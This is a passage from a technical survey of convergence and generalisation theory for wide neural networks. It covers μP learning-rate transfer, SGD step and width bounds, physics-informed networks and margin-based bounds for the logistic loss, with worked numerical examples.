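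The exponents depend on the optimiser. Adam, the most common choice for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives the resulting μP learning rate for hidden layers as a base rate divided by the width. In practice, one tunes the rate at a base width and divides it by the ratio of the new width to the base width, so going from width 1,000 to 4,000 divides Adam's hidden-layer rate by 4. For a variant of Muon, a recent optimiser, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives a rate that falls with the square root of the width, so the same change divides the rate by 2.

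### What is proved about transfer

The first proof that the best step size converges is recent. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, considers deep linear networks trained by full gradient descent on the mean squared loss, with the first and last layers frozen. Let K be the matrix of inner products between training inputs, divided by d, and suppose Ky is not zero. After one step, the best step size under μP is within order m^(−1/2) of

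(n/L) · yᵀKy/‖Ky‖²,

where L counts the trained matrices. For any fixed number of steps the best step size also converges to a positive constant, provided the infinite-width loss has a single best step size. Under the standard parameterisation the one-step optimum goes to zero. Hayou's simulations used widths from 128 to 8,192, and there it fell at close to the rate 1/m that the kernel calculation gives. Under μP the error shrank as m^(−1/2) up to a width of about 1,000 and faster beyond that, which Hayou could not explain.

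Hayou also states, without a detailed proof, that the best step size grows without limit in the NTK parameterisation. This appears to be a mistake, because the kernel is of order one there and a step size that grows with m would eventually make training diverge. Du and colleagues' theorem uses a constant step size.

Convergence of the best step size is useful only if reusing it costs little. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, compare two losses: the extra loss from reusing the narrow network's step size in an infinitely wide one, and the gap between the best losses at the two widths. Transfer is fast if the first becomes negligible next to the second. They train a single hidden matrix under μP, which makes the dynamics exactly those of the fixed-kernel model. As T grows, the best constant step size at infinite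 width approaches 2n/(λ₁ + λᵣ), where λ₁ and λᵣ are the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues of K. (For a summed loss the n disappears, and with the kernel eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3 the same formula gives η = 2, the best value for the two inputs 60° apart.)

Sakai and Imaizumi's main theorem allows the number of steps T to grow with the width m. The labels must have a component along both extreme eigenvectors, and T must grow more slowly than √m. The ratio of the two losses is then of order T/(q√m), with q = (λ₁ − λᵣ)/(λ₁ + λᵣ). Ignoring a constant factor, this is 0.42 at m = 1,000 and 0.21 at m = 4,000 for T = 10 and q = ¾. They checked the rates with four training inputs, widths from 256 to about a million, and 256 random starts at each width. The measured exponents were close to the predicted ones.

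They also give an example where fast transfer fails because all the eigenvalues of K are equal. The best step size still converges, but both losses shrink as m^(−T) and their ratio does not go to zero. An infinitely wide network fits the data in one step here, so the loss at finite width comes entirely from the error in the kernel.

### Large steps under the standard parameterisation

Many practitioners keep the standard parameterisation and retune a single step size at each width. The best step size should fall as 1/m according to the kernel calculation, but in practice it often falls more slowly. Haas, Bordt and colleagues trace this discrepancy to the loss function in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025). With the squared loss, the gradient at the output is f − y, so an output that overshoots produces an even larger correction. With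 cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a softmax turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities, so no entry of the gradient at the output can exceed 1 in size.

For networks with at least two hidden layers trained by SGD, they prove that the step size η must be of order 1/m with the squared loss. With cross-entropy, η can be of order 1/√m. At this larger step size, the raw outputs grow as √m, but the activations and gradients stay bounded and the hidden layers keep learning. When the width m increases from 1,000 to 4,000, the largest stable step size therefore falls by a factor of 4 with the squared loss but only 2 with cross-entropy.

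Haas and colleagues' measurements fit these exponents well. They trained fully connected networks up to width 16,384 on images, and GPT-style language models up to width 4,096 (1.4 billion weights). With SGD, the best step size usually stayed close to the stability limit and followed the predicted power of m. With Adam, the language models' best step size fell roughly as 1/√m, and closer to 1/m when the trainable scale parameters in the normalisation layers were removed. They also tested a rival explanation, that weight updates and activations gradually become less aligned in wide networks, but the alignment hardly depended on width even after 2,000 batches.

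For the squared loss, these experiments support the step sizes in the convergence theorems. For cross-entropy, the step sizes used are larger than a fixed-kernel analysis allows, so that analysis cannot give the number of steps.

### Transfer in language models

μP changes several things at once, and most of its benefit may come from one of them. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, trained GPT-style models at widths from 128 to 2,048, each for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens. For AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, they list four differences between μP and the standard parameterisation, and they tried all 16 combinations.

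The decisive difference was the learning rate of the embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token. The standard parameterisation divides this rate by the width, like all the others, but the lookup involves no sum over neurons, so nothing requires the division. Removing it made the standard parameterisation match μP on all three measures of transfer, and adding it to μP caused the same instability as in the standard version. When they lowered the embedding layer's learning rate partway through a μP run, a loss gap of about 0.1 to 0.2 remained at the end, and the gap was larger the earlier they switched. They ran each configuration with a single random seed, but the effect is unlikely to be chance because it appears in both directions and across widths.

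Other recent measurements show that a learning rate can carry over between widths, and not only under μP. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) normalises the rows of each update and finds nearly the same best peak learning rate for models of very different sizes, each trained on 3 billion tokens. One of its normalisations works even though it does not meet the usual assumptions of μP theory.

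Learning rates transfer less reliably across widths when the number of steps grows with width. μP's derivation assumes a fixed number of steps as the width goes to infinity, and Sakai and Imaizumi's theorem requires the number of steps T to be well below √m, where m is the width. At a width of 2,048, √m is about 45, but Kalra and Barkeshli used 10,000 steps. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, the number of steps grows as m². In that setting, their models became more sensitive to errors in the transferred rate as weight decay increased. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μP transfer works mainly early in training and that longer runs need an adjusted weight decay.

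Another remedy is to lower the learning rate for longer training runs. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) multiplies the rate by D^(−0.32), where D is the number of training tokens, so a run on 16 times as many tokens uses about 0.41 times the rate. With this correction, using a single base rate instead of tuning each case separately raised the loss by at most 0.004 nats across the widths tested and at most 0.005 across training lengths.

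## Stochastic gradient descent and the price of noise

Mini-batch SGD replaces the full gradient with an average over B randomly chosen examples,

G = (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ = ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

On average, G equals the gradient of the mean training loss F, but a step on a particular batch can raise F. A convergence proof must therefore also show that the noise in G does not cancel the progress and that unlucky batches do not move the weights too far from their starting point. In the published bounds, both requirements call for a smaller step size and a wider network.

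### Why the noise can vanish

The step counts in the SGD theorems for wide networks grow as log(1/ε) rather than the usual 1/ε. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that SGD is known to converge linearly if a single choice of parameters minimises every example's loss at once. Such a choice exists for a network that can fit all its labels.

The fixed-kernel model shows the mechanism. Here the network is linear in its weights w. Let w* be the weights closest to the start that fit every label, and let gᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ), whose squared length is ½ in the wide two-layer ReLU network. A step on example i alone moves w by ηrᵢgᵢ, where rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ). Because w* fits example i, rᵢ is the inner product of gᵢ with w* − w, and the new squared distance to w* is

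‖w − w*‖² − 2ηrᵢ² + ½η²rᵢ².

Progress and overshoot are both proportional to rᵢ², so a constant η keeps them in balance all the way to zero loss. At η = 2 the squared distance falls by 2rᵢ². The average over all n examples is 2‖r‖²/n, which is at least 2λ0/n times the squared distance. Reducing the expected squared distance to ε times its initial value therefore takes at most

T = (n/(2λ0)) log(1/ε)

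steps, each with a single gradient evaluation.

If no weights fit every label, the noise does not vanish. Suppose the same input appears twice, with labels +1 and −1. The best output is 0, but every step moves the output a fraction h of the way towards one of the labels. Its variance settles at h/(2 − h), which is 0.053 for h = 0.1. Reducing the variance to 0.001 takes h = 0.002 and about fifty times as many steps, so T grows as 1/ε. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that all inputs are at least φ apart.

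In the example of two inputs 60° apart, a step with η = 2 fits the chosen example exactly and changes the other output by a third as much. After the first step, picking the same example again does nothing, while picking the other divides the squared error by 9. The expected factor per step is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 5/9, and a millionfold reduction of the expected error in the slow direction takes 25 steps. Half of all runs get there within 14, because a few unlucky runs dominate the expectation. (Full gradient descent with its best constant step size needs 7 steps, which is also 14 gradient evaluations.)

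### Keeping every iterate near the start

In a real network, the bounds on the gradient hold only near the initial weights. Zou and Gu's proof that SGD stays in this region has four steps, given here for a network with one output and with most constants omitted.

They begin with the expected loss. Near the start, ‖∇F‖² is at least of order mφF/n². The expected progress in a step is η‖∇F‖², while the variance of G is at most of order mF/B and adds up to η²L²m²F/B to the loss. Progress wins if

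η = O(Bφ/(L²mn²)),

and the expected loss then shrinks by a factor 1 − a per step, with a of order ηmφ/n². Full gradient descent allows η of order 1/(L²m), so the noise has already made the step n²/(Bφ) times smaller.

A falling expectation does not keep an individual run near the start, so the proof next follows log F. In the worst case the batch contains the examples with the largest losses, and ‖G‖² is then of order mnF/B. Such a batch can raise log F by at most b, which is of order ηm√(n/B). On average, log F falls by at least a per step. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random changes can stray from its expected path, gives

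log F(t) ≤ log F(0) − at + b√(2t log(1/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. (Azuma's inequality also needs a limit on how far log F can fall in a step, which follows from the same bound on G.) For small t the square root can outweigh the progress. Half of the progress, at/2, offsets all but b² log(1/δ)/a of it, and this remainder is of order ηmn³ log(1/δ)/(Bφ). To keep it below log 2, Zou and Gu set δ = 1/m and take

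η = O(Bφ/(n³m log m)).

The loss then stays below 2F(0)e^(−at/2) throughout the run. This is stronger than the theorem's own statement, which concerns only the expected loss.

The third step adds up the distances η‖G‖, again assuming the worst batch each time. The last step finds how far the weights may move before neuron switching spoils the progress. This limit is shorter for SGD because the switching term contains the norm of the noisy G instead of ‖∇F‖. Requiring the total distance to stay below the limit gives the required width.

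| Quantity | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 1/(L²m) | Bφ/(n³m log m) |
| Distance moved | n/√(φm) | n^(5/2)/(φ√(Bm)) |
| Distance allowed | φ^(3/2)/(n³L⁶) | φ³B^(3/2)/(n⁶L⁶) |
| Width | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | n¹⁷L¹²/(B⁴φ⁸) |
| Steps, without log(1/ε) | n²L²/φ | n⁵ log(m)/(Bφ²) |
| Gradients evaluated | n³L²/φ | n⁵ log(m)/φ² |

The table omits constants and logarithms, except for log m in the SGD step size and counts. For n = 1,000, φ = 0.1 and B = 1, the SGD path is 100,000 times as long as the gradient descent path at the same width, and the allowed distance is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ times as long.

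### The theorem and its log m

In full, the theorem requires

m = Ω(k n¹⁷L¹² log³(m)/(B⁴φ⁸)) and η = O(kBφ/(n³m log m)),

where k is the number of outputs. With probability at least 1 − O(1/n), SGD then reaches an expected training loss of ε within

T = O(n⁵ log(m) log²(1/ε)/(Bφ²))

steps. The square on log(1/ε) looks like a slip, because the proof and the introduction both have a single logarithm. At ε = 0.001 the difference is a factor of 6.9. The depth L is missing from T because the limit on η from Azuma's inequality is the stricter one as long as L² is less than about n log m.

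With n = 1,000, φ = 0.1, L = 10 and B = 1, the required width for SGD is 10⁷¹, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 10⁴⁰ for gradient descent. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps and divides the required width by 16. For two-layer networks, Zou and Gu lower the required width to n¹¹/(φ⁵B), or 10³⁸ in this example, with the same number of steps. They track the largest movement of any single neuron, which gives a better bound on the effect of switching.

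The step count grows slowly with width, and increasing m from 10⁶ to 10¹² doubles it. The growth is even slower at the widths the theorem covers. At m = 10⁷¹, log m is 163, and m would have to reach 10¹⁴² to double it.

Even this growth comes from a choice made in the proof. The factor is log(1/δ), where δ is the chance that the bound on log F fails at a given step. Allen-Zhu and colleagues require a failure probability of e^(−Ω(log² m)), so their step count contains log² m, which quadruples as m grows from 10⁶ to 10¹². Zou and Gu's argument has to hold at all T steps together, with total failure probability 1/n. For this, δ = 1/(nT) is enough, and it would replace log m with log(nT), which does not contain the width. They use δ = 1/m instead, which requires m ≥ nT. Formally, the required width then depends on ε, but at m = 10⁷¹ the condition holds until log(1/ε) reaches about 10⁴⁸.

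Apart from the logarithms, Allen-Zhu and colleagues' SGD theorem has the same form, with T proportional to log(1/ε)/(Bφ²) times an unspecified polynomial in n and L. Zou and Gu give the power of n in that polynomial as 7, compared with 5 in their own bound. They also quote the width Allen-Zhu and colleagues require as n²⁴L¹²B/φ⁸, but the original theorem divides by B instead of multiplying by it. Zou and Gu's result therefore improves the width by a factor of n⁷B³, not the n⁷B⁵ they report.

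### Is SGD really more expensive?

According to these bounds, SGD needs more gradient evaluations than gradient descent. In the example with B = 1, gradient descent evaluates 10¹² log(1/ε) gradients and SGD evaluates 1.6 × 10¹⁹ log(1/ε). The batch size B cancels from the SGD total, so changing it doesn't narrow the gap.

At B = n, much of the gap between the two bounds must come from the proof. A batch of n examples drawn without replacement is the whole training set, so SGD and gradient descent are then the same algorithm, but the SGD theorem gives more than ten million times as many steps as the gradient descent theorem.

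For B = 1, the excess is the product of two factors. The first, n/φ or 10,000, comes from comparing the largest possible noise with the smallest possible progress. Wu, Du and Ward removed a similar factor for full gradient descent. The other, n log(m)/L² or about 1,600, comes from controlling log F with high probability.

In the fixed-kernel model, noise and progress can be compared exactly, and SGD usually needs fewer gradient evaluations than gradient descent. Gradient descent with step size 1/‖H‖ needs about (n‖H‖/(2λ0)) log(1/ε) evaluations to reduce the squared distance to w* by a factor of ε, while single-example SGD needs at most (n/(2λ0)) log(1/ε). The ratio of the first count to the second is ‖H‖, which lies between ½ and n/2. For 1,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions, ‖H‖ is of order 10, so SGD needs roughly a tenth as many evaluations. Full gradient descent has to take short steps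 because similar examples push the weights in the same direction and their effects add up, which doesn't happen when each step uses a single example.

A proof for networks of finite width must also bound the drift of the kernel, which the fixed-kernel model ignores. But this drift shrinks as the network widens, so it is no reason to expect a lasting penalty of ten million. The large penalty for noise is best read as a property of the current proofs.

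### Physics-informed networks and a different proof

Much of the recent work on SGD bounds concerns physics-informed neural networks, which approximate the solution of a differential equation. Their training loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at sample points inside a region and from matching the prescribed values at points on its boundary. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Wide Two-Layer Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Jin and Wu (2025) prove linear convergence of mini-batch SGD for the Poisson equation. They train both layers and allow activations such as tanh, softplus and the cube of the ReLU.

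The proof uses a stopping time instead of following log F. It stops at the first step where some neuron has moved too far or the loss has grown by a factor of √m. Until then the expected loss shrinks geometrically, which bounds the expected movement up to the stopping time. This bound falls as 1/√m, apart from logarithms, so by Markov's inequality a run is unlikely ever to exceed either limit. The argument requires a width that grows as 1/δ̃², where δ̃ controls the chance of exceeding a limit. The theorem's "expected loss" should be read as the expected loss over runs that have stayed within both limits, since that is what the proof bounds.

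The same method should also work in Zou and Gu's setting. The only remaining limit on the step size would come from the expected loss, and T would fall to order n⁴L² log(1/ε)/(Bφ²), which does not depend on m.

Jin and Wu's own bound does contain the width, for another reason. Their step size is at most of order λ/(C⁴M¹²), where λ is the sum of the smallest eigenvalues of the two layers' kernels. M is 1 plus a bound on the longest initial weight vector,

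M = 1 + √(2(d+1) log(2m(d+1)/δ)),

and C ≥ 1 measures how steep the activation and its derivatives can be for inputs up to M. The number of steps is of order (C⁴M¹²/λ²) log(1/ε). For d = 2 and δ = 0.01, M is about 12 at m = 10⁶ and 15 at 10¹². The factor M¹² is then about 9 × 10¹² at the smaller width, and 18 times that at the larger. This growth is slack too: the kernel averages over neurons, and its infinite-width limit does not depend on m, but the proof treats every neuron as if it had the longest weight vector. The batch size does not appear in the bound either, so the guaranteed number of gradient evaluations is lowest for the smallest batches.

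For full gradient descent on two-layer networks with the cubed ReLU, *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks* raises the allowed step size from the order of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to the reciprocal of its largest. Wu, Du and Ward made the corresponding improvement for regression.

Other work changes the assumptions or the algorithm. Zeng and Gu (2025), in *Optimization and generalization analysis for two-layer physics-informed neural networks without over-parametrization*, make assumptions about the target function and obtain a width threshold that depends on ε and the problem but not on the number of samples. Above this width, SGD brings both the training loss and the expected loss below O(ε). Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse projected SGD, which moves the weights back into a chosen set after each step, and derive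 joint conditions on the network, the sample size and the optimisation settings. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) studies convergence for Adam.

### One pass over fresh data

The theorems so far cover methods that reuse a fixed training set. In one-pass SGD, each step uses one new example, so T steps need T examples. The natural quantity to bound is the prediction error on new data, which includes both optimisation and estimation error.

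Xu and Zhu (2021), in *One-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove such a bound for the ReLU network of Du and colleagues. The labels are f*(x) plus noise, and the step size at step t is at most θ/(t+1) with θ < ¼. The expected root-mean-square error after T steps is then at most the sum of three terms:

- the initial error times a factor of about T^(−θλ), if the step size is as large as allowed
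- the part of the initial error outside the kernel eigenspaces with eigenvalues of at least λ
- a floor roughly proportional to θ.

The bound holds for every eigenvalue λ of the integral operator that Su and Yang use, so the best choice applies. It needs a width of at least a constant times

d² + (T^(2θ)/θ)⁹ + (log(T)/δ)⁹,

which grows with the length of the run.

Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Overparametrized Multi-layer Neural Networks*, extend the streaming result to deep networks and include the kernel contributions of all layers. With a fixed training set, controlling n² kernel entries is enough. A stream can contain any input, so the kernel has to be close to its infinite-width limit for all inputs at once. A key step is showing that the number of different on–off patterns of the neurons grows only polynomially with m, although mL neurons could in principle have 2^(mL) patterns.

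Xu and Zhu criticise the SGD theorems of Allen-Zhu and colleagues and of Zou and Gu because, after rescaling, their step size, which they call extremely small, falls as 1/log m. Xu and Zhu's own step size does not depend on the width. But the logarithm is only a minor part of the problem, since at m = 10¹² it reduces the step size by a factor of 28, while the factor φ/n³ in Zou and Gu's step size is 10⁻¹⁰ for n = 1,000 and φ = 0.1.

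The shrinking step size has a much higher cost. Suppose there is no label noise, the inputs are uniform on the sphere, and f* is a polynomial of unit size whose eigenvalues are all at least 0.1. For an error of 0.1, Xu and Zhu take θ = 1/60 and require

T ≥ 60^(1/(θλ)) = 60⁶⁰⁰,

or about 10¹⁰⁶⁷ examples. The width condition then calls for about 10³³⁶ neurons.

Without label noise, the step size for the fixed-kernel model doesn't need to shrink, because the gradient noise again vanishes with the error. At η = 2, each new example lowers the squared distance to w* by twice the squared error on that example. The squared errors in a run therefore sum to at most half the initial squared distance. For this target, the initial squared distance is at most 1/λ = 10, so the sum is at most 5. Over 500 steps, the mean squared error is then at most 0.01, or a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

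## Classification with the logistic loss

The theorems for the squared loss need λ0 because they guarantee a fit to any labels, even those lying entirely along the slowest eigenvector. A classifier with labels of +1 and −1 only has to give each output the right sign. The proof therefore assumes only that some network close to the random initialization classifies the training data well, and it compares gradient descent with that network. In this section, the training loss R̂ is the mean of the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), over the training examples. This loss is always positive but approaches zero as the outputs grow in magnitude with the right signs.

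### The comparison network

Let W̄ be any fixed set of weights near the start W(0). For a network with L hidden layers, Li and colleagues prove that the average loss over T steps of gradient descent satisfies

(1/T) Σₜ R̂(W(t)) ≤ 3R̂(W̄) + ‖W(0) − W̄‖²/(ηT).

Gradient descent doesn't need to know W̄ or to end up there. The derivation is easiest for the two-layer ReLU network, whose gradient ∇f(x) has length at most 1. Expand the squared distance to W̄ after one step:

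‖W(t+1) − W̄‖² = ‖W(t) − W̄‖² − 2η⟨∇R̂, W(t) − W̄⟩ + η²‖∇R̂‖².

The slope of the logistic loss on one example has size q = 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))), which equals 1 − exp(−loss), so q is at most 1 and at most the loss. The norm of ∇R̂ is at most the average of q, so its square is at most R̂(W(t)).

For the inner product, suppose first that the network is linear in its weights. The loss is then convex, and the inner product is at least R̂(W(t)) − R̂(W̄). A real network departs from linearity by up to some amount ν on each training example. This changes the inner product by at most ν times the average of q, and so by at most νR̂(W(t)). Putting the pieces together gives

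‖W(t+1) − W̄‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W̄‖² − η(2 − 2ν − η) R̂(W(t)) + 2ηR̂(W̄).

With η ≤ ½ and ν ≤ ¼, the bracket is at least 1. Summing over T steps cancels the intermediate distances and gives the stated inequality with 2 in place of 3. Li and colleagues get 3 because they attribute part of the overshoot to the comparison network, which allows step sizes up to 4/(5L).

The same sum shows that ‖W(t) − W̄‖² never exceeds ‖W(0) − W̄‖² + 3ηT R̂(W̄). The weights therefore stay in the region where ν is small, which completes the induction. The bound holds for the average loss over the T steps, so it also holds for the smallest loss among them, but not necessarily for the last one.

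### From a margin to a step count

The kernel margin supplies a good W̄. Suppose a direction U of length 1 satisfies

yᵢ⟨∇f(xᵢ), U⟩ ≥ γ for every training example,

where the gradients are those at the start. Li and colleagues create the last hidden layer's neurons in pairs with equal weights and opposite output signs, so all initial outputs are zero. Moving a distance s along U then gives every example an output of about sγ with the right sign. They take s = 2 log(T)/γ, so that even if half of this is lost to nonlinearity, each output is at least log T and each loss at most 1/T. The inequality becomes

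(1/T) Σₜ R̂(W(t)) ≤ 3/T + 4(log T)²/(γ²ηT),

which is the rate 1/(γ²T) up to logarithms.

In deep networks, the pairing also makes the initial gradient zero in every layer except the last hidden one, so γ in this theorem measures only how well that layer's features separate the classes.

A logarithmic step count is impossible for this loss, at least under gradient flow. The loss R̂ falls at the rate ‖∇R̂‖², which is at most R̂² for the two-layer network, so R̂ at time t is at least 1/(1/R̂(0) + t). Reducing the loss from log 2 ≈ 0.69 to 0.001 therefore takes at least 998 units of training time, however large the margin is.

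Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, give explicit constants for the two-layer network. They set

s = (4/γ)(√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε)),

and prove that T = 2s²/(ηε) steps bring the average loss below ε for any η ≤ 1. With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.001, n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and η = 1, this is 5.7 × 10⁸ steps. The bare formula 1/(γ²ε) gives 100,000, so the constants and logarithms account for a factor of several thousand.

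### Why the width can be polylogarithmic

Ji and Telgarsky's width condition is m ≥ 4096s²/γ⁶, which depends on n and 1/ε only through the logarithms in s. In the example, it requires 1.2 × 10¹⁵ neurons for n = 1,000 and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for n = 1,000,000. The same increase in n multiplies the n⁶ factor in Du and colleagues' width condition by 10¹⁸.

The dependence on n is weak because the proof only has to control n numbers, the margins of the examples. Each margin is an average over m neurons, and by Hoeffding's inequality it differs from its infinite-width value by at most √(2 log(n/δ)/m) on all n examples at once. The eigenvalue argument instead requires an n × n matrix to stay close to its starting value, with a change that is small relative to λ0.

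The number of steps grows as 1/ε and the weights could drift further with each one, so keeping a power of 1/ε out of the width takes more care. The margin limits the drift, because every step moves the weights along U by at least ¾γη times the average of q. Since W(t) stays within √2·s of W̄, the total progress along U is at most (1 + √2)s. The sum of these averages, multiplied by η, is therefore at most 4s/γ, and no neuron moves further than 4s/(γ√m). Earlier proofs bounded the sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which left a factor of √T and hence a power of 1/ε in the width.

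The power of γ in the width bound comes from neurons switching on or off. If a fraction p of them switch on or off at some input, the comparison network's output there can change by about 4sp/γ. This change has to stay well below sγ, so p can be at most of order γ². Since p is roughly the distance a neuron moves, which is 4s/(γ√m), the width m must be at least of order s²/γ⁶. As s is itself of order 1/γ, the required width grows as 1/γ⁸.

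A width of 1/γ⁸ is polylogarithmic in n only if γ shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log n. Ji and Telgarsky show that this can happen in an example called noisy XOR. The first two coordinates of an input are (±1, 0) for the label +1 and (0, ±1) for the label −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs, and the whole input is multiplied by 1/√(d−1) to give it length 1. No linear classifier works, because x and −x always have the same label. Ji and Telgarsky construct a direction U from the first two coordinates of each neuron's initial weights and prove γ ≥ 1/(60d). For large d, U's margin is about 0.23/d.

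There are 2ᵈ possible inputs, so a sample of a million can come from a problem with d = 20, where γ is about 0.012. In general d can be as small as log₂ n, and 1/γ then grows only like log n. But 1/γ⁸ is already about 2 × 10¹⁵ at d = 20.

The same example gives a lower bound on the width. For d ≥ 20 and m ≤ √(d−2)/4, there are sets of four inputs that the initial features fail to separate with probability ½. Any proof that relies on a margin at initialisation therefore needs a width of at least order 1/√γ, which is far below 1/γ⁸. A narrower network might still learn the task if its weights move away from their initial values.

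For smooth activations, the required width depends on a lower power of 1/γ. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, state the comparison argument in terms of g(ε), the distance from the start to weights with training error ε. They bound the training error by g(1/T)²/T and the generalisation error by g(1/T)²/n, and both bounds require a width of order g(1/T)⁴. With margin γ, g(ε) is about log(1/ε)/γ, so the width is 1/γ⁴ up to logarithms. At γ = 0.1 that is 10⁴ instead of 10⁸, ignoring constants.

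### Deep networks

Ji and Telgarsky avoid the error ν with the identity ⟨∇f(x), W⟩ = f(x), which holds because the two-layer ReLU network's output doubles when its trained weights double. The identity fails when several layers are trained, but Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019) found in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* that the proof works with a constant ν, as in the derivation above. In a deep ReLU network ν falls only as m^(−1/6), so requiring ν ≤ 0.01 instead of ν ≤ ½ would multiply the required width by 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰.

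The theorem uses the best training loss ε* of any linear model on the initial gradients within a radius B of the start, rather than a margin. B is measured in the 1/√m scaling used here. Gradient descent reaches a loss of at most 3ε* within O(L²B²/ε*) steps. The width must be a power of B and L times log^(4/3)(n/δ).

Li and colleagues sharpen the estimate of ν to L^(8/3)B^(4/3)/m^(1/6), up to logarithms. Setting this equal to a constant gives m = L¹⁶B⁸. Since B is of order 1/γ, the required width is L¹⁶/γ⁸. Chen and colleagues' analysis gives L²²/γ⁸, which is a million times larger when L = 10.

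### Following the bound to the test error

The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions is the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) over functions f in the set, averaged over random signs σᵢ. It measures how well the set can fit random labels. If it is small, training and test error are close for every function in the set.

Gradient descent stays within a ball of radius B around its starting weights, so the complexity measure only needs to cover functions in that ball. If the network is nearly linear in its weights there, the largest correlation between its outputs and random signs σᵢ is about B times the length of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ∇f(xᵢ). The random signs make the gradients partly cancel, so this length is about 1/√n. The complexity is therefore about B/√n, or 1/(γ√n), regardless of the number of weights.

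Ji and Telgarsky confine each neuron to its own small ball, which is a looser constraint, and get a test error of order 1/(γ²√n). With their constants and γ = 0.1, n = 10⁶, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is about 23, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at around a billion examples.

A smooth loss fluctuates less when it is small, which gives a faster rate. If c is the complexity, the gap between the test loss and the training loss R̂ is at most of order c√R̂ + c², up to logarithms and a term for the largest possible loss. Once R̂ falls to c², the bound is of order c², or 1/(γ²n). With γ = 0.1 and n = 10⁶, that is 0.0001, compared with c = 0.01.

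*Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains this rate for networks with one hidden layer. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025) used algorithmic stability to obtain it for deep networks with smooth activations, and Li and colleagues now prove it for deep ReLU networks. The table follows Li and colleagues' comparison and omits constants and logarithmic factors. All five results give a training error of 1/(γ²T).

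| Result | Network | Width | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | One hidden layer, ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Lei and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Chen and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | L²²/γ⁸ | The smaller of 4ᴸL²√m/(γ√n) and L^(3/2)/(γ√n) + L^(11/3)/(m^(1/6)γ^(4/3)) |
| Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar | Deep, smooth | 1/γ^(6L+4) | e^(O(L))/(γ²n) |
| Li and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²n) |

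The width L¹⁶/γ⁸ is enough only for the training error. Li and colleagues' theorem on test error requires a further factor of n³d. With L = 2, γ = 0.1, n = 10⁶ and d = 100, this raises the width from 7 × 10¹² to 7 × 10³². Li and colleagues leave open whether a polylogarithmic width is enough for their test bound in deep networks.

The factor L⁶ comes mostly from the term for the largest possible loss. Within the ball, the output on a new input can change by up to L² times the radius, and the bound includes the square of this amount.

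### How many steps are worth taking

The test bound is the sum of a training term, 1/(γ²ηT), and an estimation term, 1/(γ²n). They are equal when ηT = n, and γ cancels. For γ = 0.1, n = 10⁶ and η = 1, without depth factors, constants or logarithms:

| Steps T | Training term | Sum of both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 10⁵ | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 10⁷ | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

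After a million steps, further training can improve the guarantee by at most a factor of two. The mean loss has to fall below 0.69/n before every example is certain to be classified correctly, because a misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69. This takes about 1.4 × 10⁸ steps.

With two hidden layers, the estimation term is 64 times larger, which makes it 0.0064. The largest permitted step size is 0.4, so the training term is 250/T and matches the estimation term after about 39,000 steps. In general, the two terms are equal when ηT = n/L⁶. Li and colleagues' proof contains the smaller factor L⁴(1 + γL²) in place of L⁶. Here that factor is 22 instead of 64, which raises the count to about 110,000 steps. Their theorem sets ηT to order n, or about 2.5 million steps, which is safe but far more than the bound requires.

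Full gradient descent needs 10¹² gradient evaluations for this guarantee, because it takes a million steps on a million examples. Ji and Telgarsky prove that one pass of SGD over fresh data reaches a test error of ε with about 1/(γ²ε) examples, so 10⁶ gradient evaluations give the same error of 0.0001, again up to constants and logarithms. Their proof applies the comparison inequality to one example at a time. Each example is new when SGD reaches it, so its loss is an unbiased estimate of the current network's test loss, and the proof doesn't need a bound on Rademacher complexity. The guarantee covers the average test error of the networks SGD produces during training.

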